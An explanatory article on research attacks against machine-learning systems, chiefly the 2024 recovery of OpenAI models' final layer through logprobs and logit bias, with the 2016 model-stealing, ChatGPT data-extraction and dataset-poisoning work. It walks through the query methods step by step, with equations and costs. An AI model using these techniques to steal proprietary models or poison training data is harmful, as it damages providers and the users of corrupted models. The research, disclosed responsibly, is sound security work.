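# ETH Zurich demonstrations of model stealing, data extraction and web-scale poisoning

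## The researchers and the concepts behind the attacks

Model stealing, training-data extraction and data poisoning are three ways to attack a machine-learning system. In model stealing, an attacker queries a model to recover its parameters (the learned numbers that determine what it does) or to copy its behavior. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a model to reproduce text from its training set. In data poisoning, the attacker plants harmful examples in a training set to change any model later trained on it. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, and at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, showed that all three attacks were practical against systems in everyday use.

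The first of their three main papers appeared in February 2023. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker with 60 dollars could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, published that November, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made ChatGPT emit more than ten thousand passages of its training text for about 200 dollars in queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published in March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer, the matrix that produces a model's final scores, from two OpenAI models for under 20 dollars.

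### Who did the work

| Paper | Date | Authors | Google DeepMind | ETH Zurich | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset poisoning (Carlini and colleagues) | February 2023 | 9 | 4 | 2 | Google 1, NVIDIA 1, Robust Intelligence 1 |
| Extraction from ChatGPT (Nasr and colleagues) | November 2023 | 10 | 7 | 1 | Cornell 1, UC Berkeley 1 |
| Model stealing (Carlini and colleagues) | March 2024 | 14 | 9 | 2 | University of Washington 1, OpenAI 1, McGill 1 |

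Across the three papers, Google DeepMind accounts for 20 of the 33 author places and ETH Zurich for five, so the results are joint, with DeepMind the larger partner. On the poisoning paper, DeepMind's four authors are not a majority, though a fifth author worked elsewhere at Google. Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Jagielski of DeepMind and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich co-wrote all three papers. Eric Wallace is listed under UC Berkeley on the ChatGPT paper and under OpenAI, the company under attack, on the model-stealing paper four months later.

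Tramèr is an assistant professor of computer science and leads ETH Zurich's Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab. The lab says it designs attacks that probe a system's worst-case performance in order to understand and eventually improve its safety. A chatbot that leaks someone's private details once in ten thousand replies performs well on average but badly in the worst case, because an attacker can ask ten thousand times. Tramèr also argues for this kind of work in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Florian Tramer* page. He expects that the most dangerous AI systems will probably come from groups outside public scrutiny, and he points to computer security, where outside scrutiny has repeatedly exposed severe flaws.

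### The 2016 paper

Florian Tramèr's work on the subject predates his post in Zurich. He was at EPFL, the sister university in Lausanne, before taking his doctorate at Stanford and then spending a year at Google Brain, according to the Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer* profile. While Tramèr was at EPFL, he, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked a then-new kind of cloud service in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller company BigML let customers upload data and have the service train a model on it. Some let the model's owner charge other people for each prediction, a business that works only if buyers cannot copy the model.

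The weakness lay in how much the services returned. Along with an answer ("spam") they gave a confidence value (0.924), usually to many decimal places. For logistic regression, a simple and very common classifier, that number is enough to solve for the model. Such a classifier multiplies each of the $d$ features of an input $x$ by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

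$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

Anyone can undo the squeezing, because $\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = w \cdot x + \beta$. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to determine them.

In a made-up example with two features, the attacker sends the input (0, 0) and gets back 0.622, which converts to 0.5, so $\beta = 0.5$. The input (1, 0) returns 0.924, which converts to 2.5, so the first weight is 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.378, which converts to −0.5, so the second weight is −1. These three queries give the attacker an exact copy of the model.

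The same equation-solving method worked on real models, though it took more queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to copy the two-class models they tested. They also copied a model on Amazon's live service that recognizes handwritten digits. It had ten classes and 64 features, and therefore 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. Copying it took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. Decision trees have no such equation to solve, so the researchers instead used the confidence values to tell the branches apart. Copying a tree on BigML took 1,150 queries.

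The researchers attacked only models that they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. These models were tiny by later standards. Their example neural network had 2,225 parameters, and copying it almost perfectly took 11,125 queries, or five per parameter. At that rate nobody could copy a language model with billions of parameters, which helps to explain why the 2024 attack targeted a single layer.

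The 2016 paper also tested the obvious defense of returning less information. If a service dropped the confidence values and gave only the answer, attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Rounding the values to four or five decimal places made no difference, and rounding to two or three weakened the attack without stopping it. A service therefore has to choose between making attacks harder and giving honest customers more detailed results. OpenAI and Google faced much the same choice eight years later. Tramèr and colleagues told the affected services about the attack in February 2016 and reported no resulting change to any API.

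Tramèr and colleagues called their attack "model extraction", but "model stealing" is clearer because the ChatGPT paper uses "extraction" for pulling out training text. Stealing a model can also reveal its training data. The researchers also attacked kernel logistic regression, a less common type of classifier whose formula contains some of its training examples. When they solved for the parameters of one trained on handwritten digits, they got recognizable images of digits from the training set.

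### From text to logprobs

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into short pieces called tokens. "Unlocking" might become "un", "lock" and "ing". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. In the model-stealing paper, Carlini and colleagues give the vocabulary size as 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4.

Given some text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. For example, if the vocabulary held only three tokens and the text so far were "The capital of France is", the model might give "Paris" a logit of 5, "Lyon" 2 and "a" 1.

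The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the three powers are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. "Paris" gets a probability of 93.6%, "Lyon" 4.7% and "a" 1.7%.

A logprob is the natural logarithm of such a probability. The logprobs here are −0.07 for "Paris", −3.07 for "Lyon" and −4.07 for "a", each equal to the logit minus 5.07. Because the softmax function shifts all the scores by the same amount, the gaps between them stay the same, and someone who can see the logprobs knows almost as much as someone who can see the logits.

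A production model is one that a company serves to paying or public users. Outside programs reach it through an API (application programming interface). The program sends a prompt and some settings, and the API returns the generated text and sometimes a few numbers about it. Companies usually keep everything else private. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out even the model's size, citing competition and safety.

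No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the logits for the whole vocabulary. As of early 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the few highest-scoring tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which lets the user add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax step, for instance to stop a model from using a certain word. Suppose the API in the example reports only the top token. It returns "Paris" with a logprob of −0.07, and the score of "Lyon" stays hidden. If the user adds 4 to the logit of "Lyon", raising it from 2 to 6, "Lyon" overtakes "Paris" and the API returns "Lyon" with a logprob of −0.32. A user can make the API report any token this way, and the attack on OpenAI's models depends on it.

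### Pretraining, alignment and web-scraped data

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a model to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the line "How do I bake bread?", a base model may well add more questions, because lists of questions are common online.

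In the second stage, alignment training, developers train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and often on human judgments about which of several replies is better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The aligned model answers the question about bread as an assistant would, and it declines some requests, such as help with writing spam. Nasr and colleagues studied an aligned model, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). At first it seemed to have memorized almost nothing, and they suspected that alignment was hiding the memorized text rather than removing it. This was hard to check because OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training set.

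Other developers train on publicly available datasets, which come in two forms. Carlini and colleagues call the first kind "distributed" in their poisoning paper. The maintainer publishes a list of web addresses, each with a label or caption, but not the images themselves. One row might hold the address of a photograph on a small gardening site and the caption "red tulips in a clay pot". LAION-5B, for example, has five billion such rows, and its images would fill several hundred terabytes. Maintainers may publish only the list because of storage, privacy or copyright. Developers then download the images from the listed addresses with a tool, often one written by a third party. Months or years may have passed since the maintainer looked at an address, and the gardening site may have a new owner.

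The alternative is to download a snapshot. Wikipedia and Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) regularly save a copy of everything they hold. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same content, but that content includes whatever was on each page when it was saved. Many researchers had already studied what an attacker could do with a few bad examples in a training set. They had mostly assumed that the attacker could get those examples in, and the 2023 paper tested that assumption.

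### Responsible disclosure

In computer security, people who find a flaw customarily practice responsible disclosure, which means telling the affected party first and allowing time for a fix before publishing. They usually allow 90 days, which is enough for most repairs but prevents the owner from delaying indefinitely. Nasr and colleagues found the flaw in ChatGPT on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and gave the company the usual 90 days, which ended on November 28.

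The researchers obtained OpenAI's approval before using the model-stealing attack to take the last layers of its models. They checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. They also informed every other service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variant of the attack might work there. For the poisoning attack there was no single company to notify, so the researchers wrote to the maintainers of ten datasets, told Wikipedia about the weakness in its snapshots, and supplied a patch for the most popular downloading tool.

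The people who received advance notice of these attacks differed greatly in what they could do about them. OpenAI can change its API on its own servers for all users at once. Memorized text is harder to deal with because it is stored in the model's parameters, and removing it may require new training. The maintainer of a distributed dataset controls a list of addresses, but not the websites behind them or the copies people have already downloaded. It therefore matters what each of the three attacks changed, whether in an API, a model or a dataset, and why.

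## How a language model's outputs reveal its last layer

The last step in a language model is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn a prompt $p$ into a hidden vector $g(p)$ with $h$ entries, and the last layer $W$ turns that vector into logits:

$$\text{logits} = W \cdot g(p)$$

$W$ has $h$ columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry in the token's row by the matching entry in the hidden vector and adds the products. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. In LLaMA 65B, for example, a hidden vector with 8,192 entries produces 32,000 logits. The logits therefore cannot all vary independently, and an outsider who collects enough of them can work out $h$ and most of the information in $W$.

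The argument is easiest to follow for an API that returns every logit. Real APIs return only a few logprobs, so an attacker has to reconstruct the full list first.

### A model with four tokens

The table shows an example model with a vocabulary of four tokens and $h = 2$. It gives the rows of $W$ and the logits for three prompts, whose hidden vectors are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3).

| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1: (1, 2) | Prompt 2: (3, 1) | Prompt 3: (4, 3) |
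|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can still tell that the third output is the sum of the first two: 1 + 3 = 4, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 4 = 7 and −1 + 2 = 1. This is because the third hidden vector is the sum of the first two, and multiplying by $W$ preserves sums. Every vector with two entries is some combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The hidden vector (5, 0), for instance, is twice the second minus the first, and its logits (5, 0, 5, 5) are the same combination of the first two outputs. However many prompts the attacker sends, the outputs all lie in one two-dimensional plane inside the four-dimensional space of possible logit lists.

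Lemma 4.1 of the model-stealing paper gives the general version. If the outputs for $n$ prompts are the columns of a matrix $Q$, then $Q = W \cdot H$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors. The rank of $Q$, meaning the largest number of linearly independent columns, is at most $h$. It equals $h$ if the hidden vectors span $h$ dimensions and the columns of $W$ are linearly independent. Carlini and colleagues argue that both conditions will almost always hold, since they fail only if all the hidden vectors, or all the columns of $W$, lie in a space of fewer than $h$ dimensions.

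Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently published the same argument in the same month, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They trace it to the "softmax bottleneck", described in 2018 as a limit on what language models can express. They also show that the argument holds for logprobs, since subtracting their average from each one removes the shift that separates logprobs from logits.

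An attacker can use the plane to calculate missing logits before knowing anything about $W$. In the table, token C's logit is always A's plus B's, and D's is always A's minus B's, so an attacker who notices this needs only two logits from a new output to calculate the other two. For a real model, $h$ suitable logits are enough to calculate tens of thousands of others.

### Estimating the hidden dimension

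To find $h$, Carlini and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Send $n$ random prompts, with $n$ larger than $h$. An attacker who doesn't know $h$ can keep adding prompts until the answer stops changing.
2. Put the logits side by side in the matrix $Q$.
3. Compute the singular values of $Q$ and sort them from largest to smallest.
4. Divide each singular value by the next one. The position of the largest ratio is the estimate of $h$.

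Singular values measure how far a set of vectors extends in each of several perpendicular directions. Points scattered over a flat sheet of paper have two nonzero singular values, one for each direction along the sheet, and a third of zero because the sheet has no thickness. The three outputs in the table have singular values of 10.68, 2.43 and 0. Two are above zero, so $h = 2$.

With real outputs, counting the singular values above zero gives the wrong answer. Computers store numbers to limited precision, often 16 bits or fewer in a production model, so each logit has a small error. Suppose the API returns 4.01 instead of 4 for token A on the third prompt. The third output is no longer exactly the sum of the first two, and the singular values become roughly 10.68, 2.43 and 0.005. All three are above zero, so a simple count would give $h = 3$. The first value is about 4 times the second,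 but the second is about 500 times the third, so the largest drop comes after the second value, which correctly gives $h = 2$.

Small errors can't hide this drop because of Weyl's inequality. As Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, adding errors to a matrix can't move any singular value by more than the largest singular value of the error matrix. Here that limit is 0.01, so the third singular value has to stay below 0.01 and the second above 2.4.

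Several tests support this. Carlini and colleagues compressed LLaMA 7B from 16-bit numbers to 8 and then 4 bits, and recovered the same dimension each time with the same number of queries. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added random noise to the logits of a toy model with $h = 64$. When the noise was as large as the logits themselves, the largest ratio fell to 2.6 but still occurred at the correct position. Estimates of $W$ were more sensitive to noise, and their errors grew in proportion to it.

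The order of the tokens' logits can reveal a model's hidden dimension even without the logit values. For each prompt to Mistral-7B, an openly released model, Boyle and colleagues replaced the logits with random numbers sorted into the same order. The singular values of the resulting matrix still revealed the hidden dimension. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for this effect, which assumes that the hidden vectors roughly follow a bell curve.

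An attacker who wants only the hidden dimension $h$ can also save effort by collecting logits for just part of the vocabulary, as long as that part contains more than $h$ tokens. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 2,048, the logits of 3,000 tokens would be enough.

### Recovering the matrix

The outputs also contain a scrambled copy of $W$. In the four-token model, the first two outputs side by side are equal to $W$ times a 2 × 2 matrix:

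$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker has the matrix on the left but never sees $G$, the matrix on the far right, which holds the two hidden vectors. If the attacker knew $G$, they could multiply the left matrix by the inverse of $G$, a step similar to division, and get $W$ exactly.

In practice the attacker collects more than $h$ outputs, which reduces the effect of rounding, and uses the decomposition that produced the singular values. It writes $Q$ as $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values and the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length one. If the attacker keeps only the $h$ large singular values and multiplies both sides of $Q = W \cdot H$ by $V$, the result is

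$$U\Sigma = W \cdot (H V) = W \cdot G$$

The attacker can compute everything on the left, so the method recovers $W$ up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. This is the first half of Lemma 4.2. For LLaMA 65B, $W$ has about 262 million entries and $G$ about 67 million, so roughly a quarter of the information in the layer stays hidden.

The second half of the lemma is that no set of queries can recover $W$ exactly. Suppose someone doubles the first column of $W$ in the four-token model and halves the first entry of every hidden vector. The first prompt's hidden vector becomes (0.5, 2), and its logits are still 1, 2, 3 and −1. The two models have different last layers but answer every prompt identically, so an attacker cannot determine from the answers which one is behind the API.

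This trick fails in a real transformer, the standard design for language models. Almost all of these models have a normalization step just before the last layer, which scales the hidden vector to a fixed length. Halving one entry would change that length, but rotating the vector would not. Carlini and colleagues prove that for any rotation of the hidden vectors (with one extra condition for some types of normalization), someone could adjust the other layers to produce the rotated vectors and rotate $W$ to compensate, leaving every output unchanged. So an attacker could at best narrow $G$ down to an unknown rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, which would cut the number of unknowns by about half.

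On very small models, an attacker can learn how much $W$ stretches space in each direction. Hidden vectors of fixed length lie on a sphere, and multiplying by $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, so the attacker can work out the stretching from the ellipsoid's shape. Carlini and colleagues did this for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) does the same with a more reliable fitting method for a model with one million parameters and $h = 64$.

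Determining an ellipsoid in $h$ dimensions takes $h(h+3)/2$ points, which is 5 for an ellipse on a page and 8,394,752 for a model with $h = 4{,}096$. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of $h$. Extrapolating from timings on ellipsoids of up to 256 dimensions, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. Recovery up to a general $G$ needs only slightly more than $h$ outputs and is the version that works at production scale.

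Knowledge from outside the API might help resolve the remaining ambiguity. Companies often store the weights of large models as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, which can take only a few values. Of all the matrices $W \cdot G$, the correct one should be the only one whose entries all take those values. Carlini and colleagues raise this possibility but note that finding the right matrix is computationally hard in general.

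### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues could check their results directly on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They tested six models from three families: GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019; Pythia, a set of models made for research; and LLaMA. The last column compares the error in the recovered $W$ with 0.02, the typical difference between the real weights and those of a randomly initialized model.

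| Model | True $h$ | Estimated $h$ | Error in $W$ | Times smaller than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 | 50 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 | 33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 | 667 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 | 500 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 | 250 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 | 400 |

Five of the six estimates of $h$ were exact or off by one. The estimate for Pythia-1.4B was one too low because the sharpest drop in the singular values came just before the 2,048th. With fewer than 2,048 queries to that model, there was no drop because each new output added a new direction. Queries beyond that number added no new directions.

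GPT-2 Small is the exception. The researchers examined its hidden vectors on 10,000 queries and found that the vectors used only 757 directions at the model's normal precision. When they reran the model with more precise 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were extremely faint. The attack had therefore correctly measured how many dimensions the model was using, which is slightly fewer than it was designed to have. Khilar reproduced the effect in a toy model by confining the hidden vectors to a smaller space.

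Corrupted outputs can also push the estimate up. Finlayson and colleagues point out that such outputs need not lie in the $h$-dimensional space, so 504 of them could make a model with $h = 4{,}096$ appear to have a hidden dimension of 4,600. In their tests on Pythia models with hidden dimensions from 512 to 1,024, the drop came exactly at the true dimension.

Carlini and colleagues describe the error in $W$ for a random baseline as more than 100 to 500 times worse than for their reconstruction, but in their own figures the margin is only 33 and 50 times for the two GPT-2 models. They also calculated each error after choosing the $G$ that best matched the recovered matrix to the true one, which an attacker can't do without the true matrix. The small errors confirm that the method recovers $W \cdot G$ accurately, but the attacker still doesn't know $G$.

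A competitor can use the hidden dimension to roughly estimate a model's overall size. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known transformers with $h = 4{,}096$ have around 7 billion parameters. The estimate is less reliable for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, since these can be much larger than other models with the same hidden dimension.

The outputs can also reveal which type of normalization a model uses. One common type, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average from the hidden vector, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed vector that restores it. If the attacker subtracts the average output from all the outputs, the fixed vector cancels and the estimate of $h$ falls by one. The main alternative, RMSNorm, skips the first subtraction, so the estimate does not change. Carlini and colleagues used this difference to classify GPT-2, Pythia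 and LaMA models correctly. They also tested it on Gopher-7B, an unreleased DeepMind model that unusually combines RMSNorm with fixed vectors, and the test did not mistake it for a LayerNorm model.

### Earlier exact attacks

Researchers had previously recovered exact parameters only from small neural networks, mostly by starting at the input and working toward the output. Those attacks targeted networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The function such a network computes is made of straight pieces joined at bends, and each bend marks where one unit switches on or off.

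A network with one unit shows how an attacker can recover weights from the bends in a network's output. Let $f(x) = 2 \cdot \max(0,\, 3x - 6)$. The output is zero until $x = 2$ and then rises with slope 6. An attacker who finds the bend knows that the expression inside the unit is zero at $x = 2$. The change in slope, 6, is the incoming weight, 3, times the outgoing weight, 2. If the network has many inputs, the attacker measures the change in slope along each one, which gives the unit's incoming weights up to a common factor. After doing this for every unit in the first layer, the attacker can "peel off" that layer and start on the next.

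*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) copied a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 parameters this way. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) used a faster method to copy a network with 1.2 million parameters, but LLaMA 65B is about 54,000 times larger than that.

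Size is one of five obstacles that Carlini and colleagues list in the model-stealing paper. The ReLU attacks work by changing an input very slightly and measuring how the output changes, but a language model takes tokens, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Language models also generally use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so they lack the sharp bends that the attacks look for. They contain components, such as attention, that the earlier attacks can't handle. Their APIs also return numbers with limited precision, while the 2020 attack relied on 64-bit outputs.

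Later work has partly overcome some of these obstacles. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes an attack that needs only the network's final answer, without any scores, and reportedly took several hours on a network of 100,000 parameters. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers extensions to smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, and applies related ideas to a type of block found inside transformers. It treats the block in isolation, but in a deployed model other layers stand between the block and the API. Progress on whole networks remains small in scale. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the networks recovered from answers alone had four or six hidden layers, each only 16 units wide.

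The 2024 attack avoids most of these obstacles by starting at the last layer, which is a plain matrix multiplication whose results the attacker can see. The attacker doesn't have to control the hidden vectors or understand how the model computes them, as long as they vary enough from one prompt to the next. The attack also requires $h$ to be smaller than the vocabulary, which is true of nearly every current design, although developers could build models differently.

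### Why the attack stops at one layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer below. An attacker who has $W \cdot G$ can work backwards from any output to its hidden vector, again up to the unknown $G$. But the layers that produced that vector are nonlinear, so their outputs need not obey the rule about sums that exposed $W$.

Khilar, an independent researcher, argues that a cleverer method would not be enough to recover the lower layers, because many different lower layers produce exactly the same outputs. In one of his toy models, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in a matrix below the last layer could change without altering any output. The share is this high because he built the toy with inputs that occupy only 8 of 64 dimensions, so weights that act on the other 56 have no effect. A real model probably uses more of its dimensions, so a smaller share of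 its parameters could change unnoticed. Khilar leaves open whether anyone can prove a similar limit for realistic designs.

The ReLU attacks are a reason for some caution here, since they recover every layer of a nonlinear network. They can do so because the attacker can feed in any numbers and probe each unit at the point where its slope changes. Someone using a language model's API can only choose tokens, and so far nobody has found a way to use tokens for the same purpose on a full-sized model.

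## Recovering the last layer through OpenAI's restricted API

In early 2024 OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five highest-scoring tokens. It also let users add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Carlini and colleagues found that these two features were enough to rebuild the full list of logits, a few tokens at a time. Once they had the list for enough prompts, they could apply the singular-value method unchanged.

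### Rebuilding the logits from five logprobs

The API returns logprobs, which are harder to use than logits. With logits, an attacker could simply add a large bias to five tokens, read their logits in the reply, subtract the bias and move on to the next five. With logprobs, the softmax step also subtracts a shared amount from every score, and that amount changes whenever the attacker changes the bias.

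The attacker gets around this by comparing every token with a reference token. Let $R$ be the model's top token for some prompt, and let $z_R$ be its logit. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to another token $i$ and leaves $R$ alone. Both tokens then appear in the top five, with logprobs

$$y_i = z_i + B - L, \qquad y_R = z_R - L$$

where $L$ is the shared amount. Subtracting the first from the second removes $L$:

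$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

The last term should be $+B$, not $-B$ as Carlini and colleagues print it. Their own formula for $y_i$ gives $+B$, and so does the equivalent formula that Finlayson and colleagues derived independently.

In the earlier example, the logits after "The capital of France is" were 5 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and 1 for "a". Suppose the attacker adds 4 to "Lyon" and the API returns logprobs of −0.32 for "Lyon" and −1.32 for "Paris". The formula gives −1.32 + 0.32 + 4 = 3, which is the difference between the original logits, 5 and 2.

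One query can do this for four tokens at once. The API returns five logprobs, and one of them has to be for $R$. Since $R$ ranks first without the bias, four biased tokens can push it no lower than fifth, so the API still returns its logprob. The attacker learns how far each logit lies below $z_R$ but doesn't need $z_R$ itself, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, rebuilding the list for one prompt takes 25,000 queries.

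OpenAI charged by the token, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for a way to get more logits per token. The simplest query, with a one-token prompt and a one-token reply, yields four logits for two tokens, or half a token per logit. A longer reply lowers the cost per logit. The attacker gives some token $x$ a large bias and four other tokens a smaller one. With the right biases, $x$ always ranks first and the other four always rank next, so the model keeps repeating $x$ and the API reports all five logprobs at each step. Each step also counts as a new prompt, because the text before it is one token longer. A reply of $m$ tokens therefore yields $4m$ logits for $m + 1$ tokens. A ten-token reply lowers the cost to 0.275 tokens per logit, and very long replies bring it close to 0.25.

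### With one logprob or none

Carlini and colleagues also designed attacks on stricter APIs that a company might adopt later. In one of these, the API returns only the top token's logprob, and the user can only lower a token's logit by 1 or leave it alone. The user can no longer push "Lyon" into view. But lowering the logit of "Lyon" makes "Paris" slightly more likely, and the logprob of "Paris" rises from −0.0659 to −0.0360. If $y$ is the logprob before the change and $y'$ the logprob after it, the original probability of "Lyon" is

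$$p = \frac{e^{\,y - y'} - 1}{e^{-1} - 1} \approx 0.047$$

which matches the true value of 4.7%. The method works less well for unlikely tokens. Lowering the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million changes the top logprob by less than a millionth, and rounding can easily hide a change that small.

An attacker can recover logits even from an API that returns no logprobs, as long as it lets users add a bias to a token's logit. The attacker sets the temperature to 0, so the model always outputs its highest-scoring token, and runs a binary search on the bias. For example, if the model answers "Paris" with a bias of 2 on "Lyon" but answers "Lyon" with a bias of 4, the logits of the two tokens differ by between 2 and 4. Each further query halves this range.

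Biasing hundreds of tokens in the same query is faster. If the model outputs some token $k$, then $k$'s biased logit must be at least as high as every other token's, so a single answer gives the attacker hundreds of inequalities. The attacker keeps a range of possible values for each logit and uses these inequalities to narrow all the ranges together. In the best version, the attacker chooses the biases so that every token has a similar chance of being output, which makes each answer more informative.

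Carlini and colleagues measured how closely each method's logits agreed with the true ones. Ten bits of precision correspond to about three decimal digits.

| Method | Logprobs returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| System of equations, no reference token | 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Lowering a logit by 1 | 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | none | 7.2 | 10.0 |
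| Many tokens at once | none | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens at once, balanced biases | none | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The second method uses all five logprobs to solve for five new logits, so in theory it needs only 0.2 queries per logit, fewer than the first method. But with a large bias, the five tokens take up almost all of the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny amount left over. Rounding errors are large compared with that remainder, so the attacker has to repeat queries with different biases and still gets a less precise answer than with the first method.

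The last method is close to the best possible for an API without logprobs. An answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most 8.2 bits of information. If the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, any attack needs about 3.0 queries per logit to reach 18 bits of precision. The researchers' method needs 3.7, about 15 times as many as the reference-token method. Hiding the logprobs therefore makes the attack require many more queries but doesn't prevent it.

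### The price of ada's last layer

OpenAI's ada, a small language model, has a hidden dimension of 1,024. An attacker who wants its whole last layer needs full lists of logits for at least 1,024 prompts. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that comes to

$$1{,}024 \times 50{,}000 \approx 51 \text{ million logits}$$

At a quarter of a token per logit, the attacker pays for about 12.8 million tokens. Carlini and colleagues report a cost of $4, which would imply a price of about 31 cents per million tokens. One-token replies would double the number of tokens needed and halve the implied price to 16 cents.

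The same calculation for babbage, which has twice the hidden dimension, gives 25.6 million tokens, so the reported cost of $12 implies a price of about 47 cents per million. The paper doesn't state either model's price, so these figures can't confirm the reported costs exactly. They do show that the attack was cheap because each logit cost a tiny fraction of a cent, even though the attack needed many of them.

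### Results on five OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues tested five models that were available on January 1, 2024. They chose these because OpenAI had given permission in advance. They used the reference-token method because it was the most precise and needed the fewest queries.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full last layer | Error in $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
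| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered hidden dimensions were exactly right. This is better evidence than the tests on open models, since the researchers did not know the answers beforehand. They published the first three dimensions because OpenAI had since retired those models. They withheld those of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request.

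The researchers extracted the full last layer only from ada and babbage, not from any GPT-3.5 model. They write in the main text that the layer-stealing attack worked on all five models, but they explain in the notes to their results that they did not run it on the other three, to protect the weights.

The errors for ada and babbage are about as small as those for the two GPT-2 models in the earlier tests, and again they measure the match only up to the unknown matrix $G$. The researchers also found from the saved outputs that ada and babbage both use LayerNorm. They could not test GPT-3.5 for LayerNorm because they had already deleted its outputs for security reasons.

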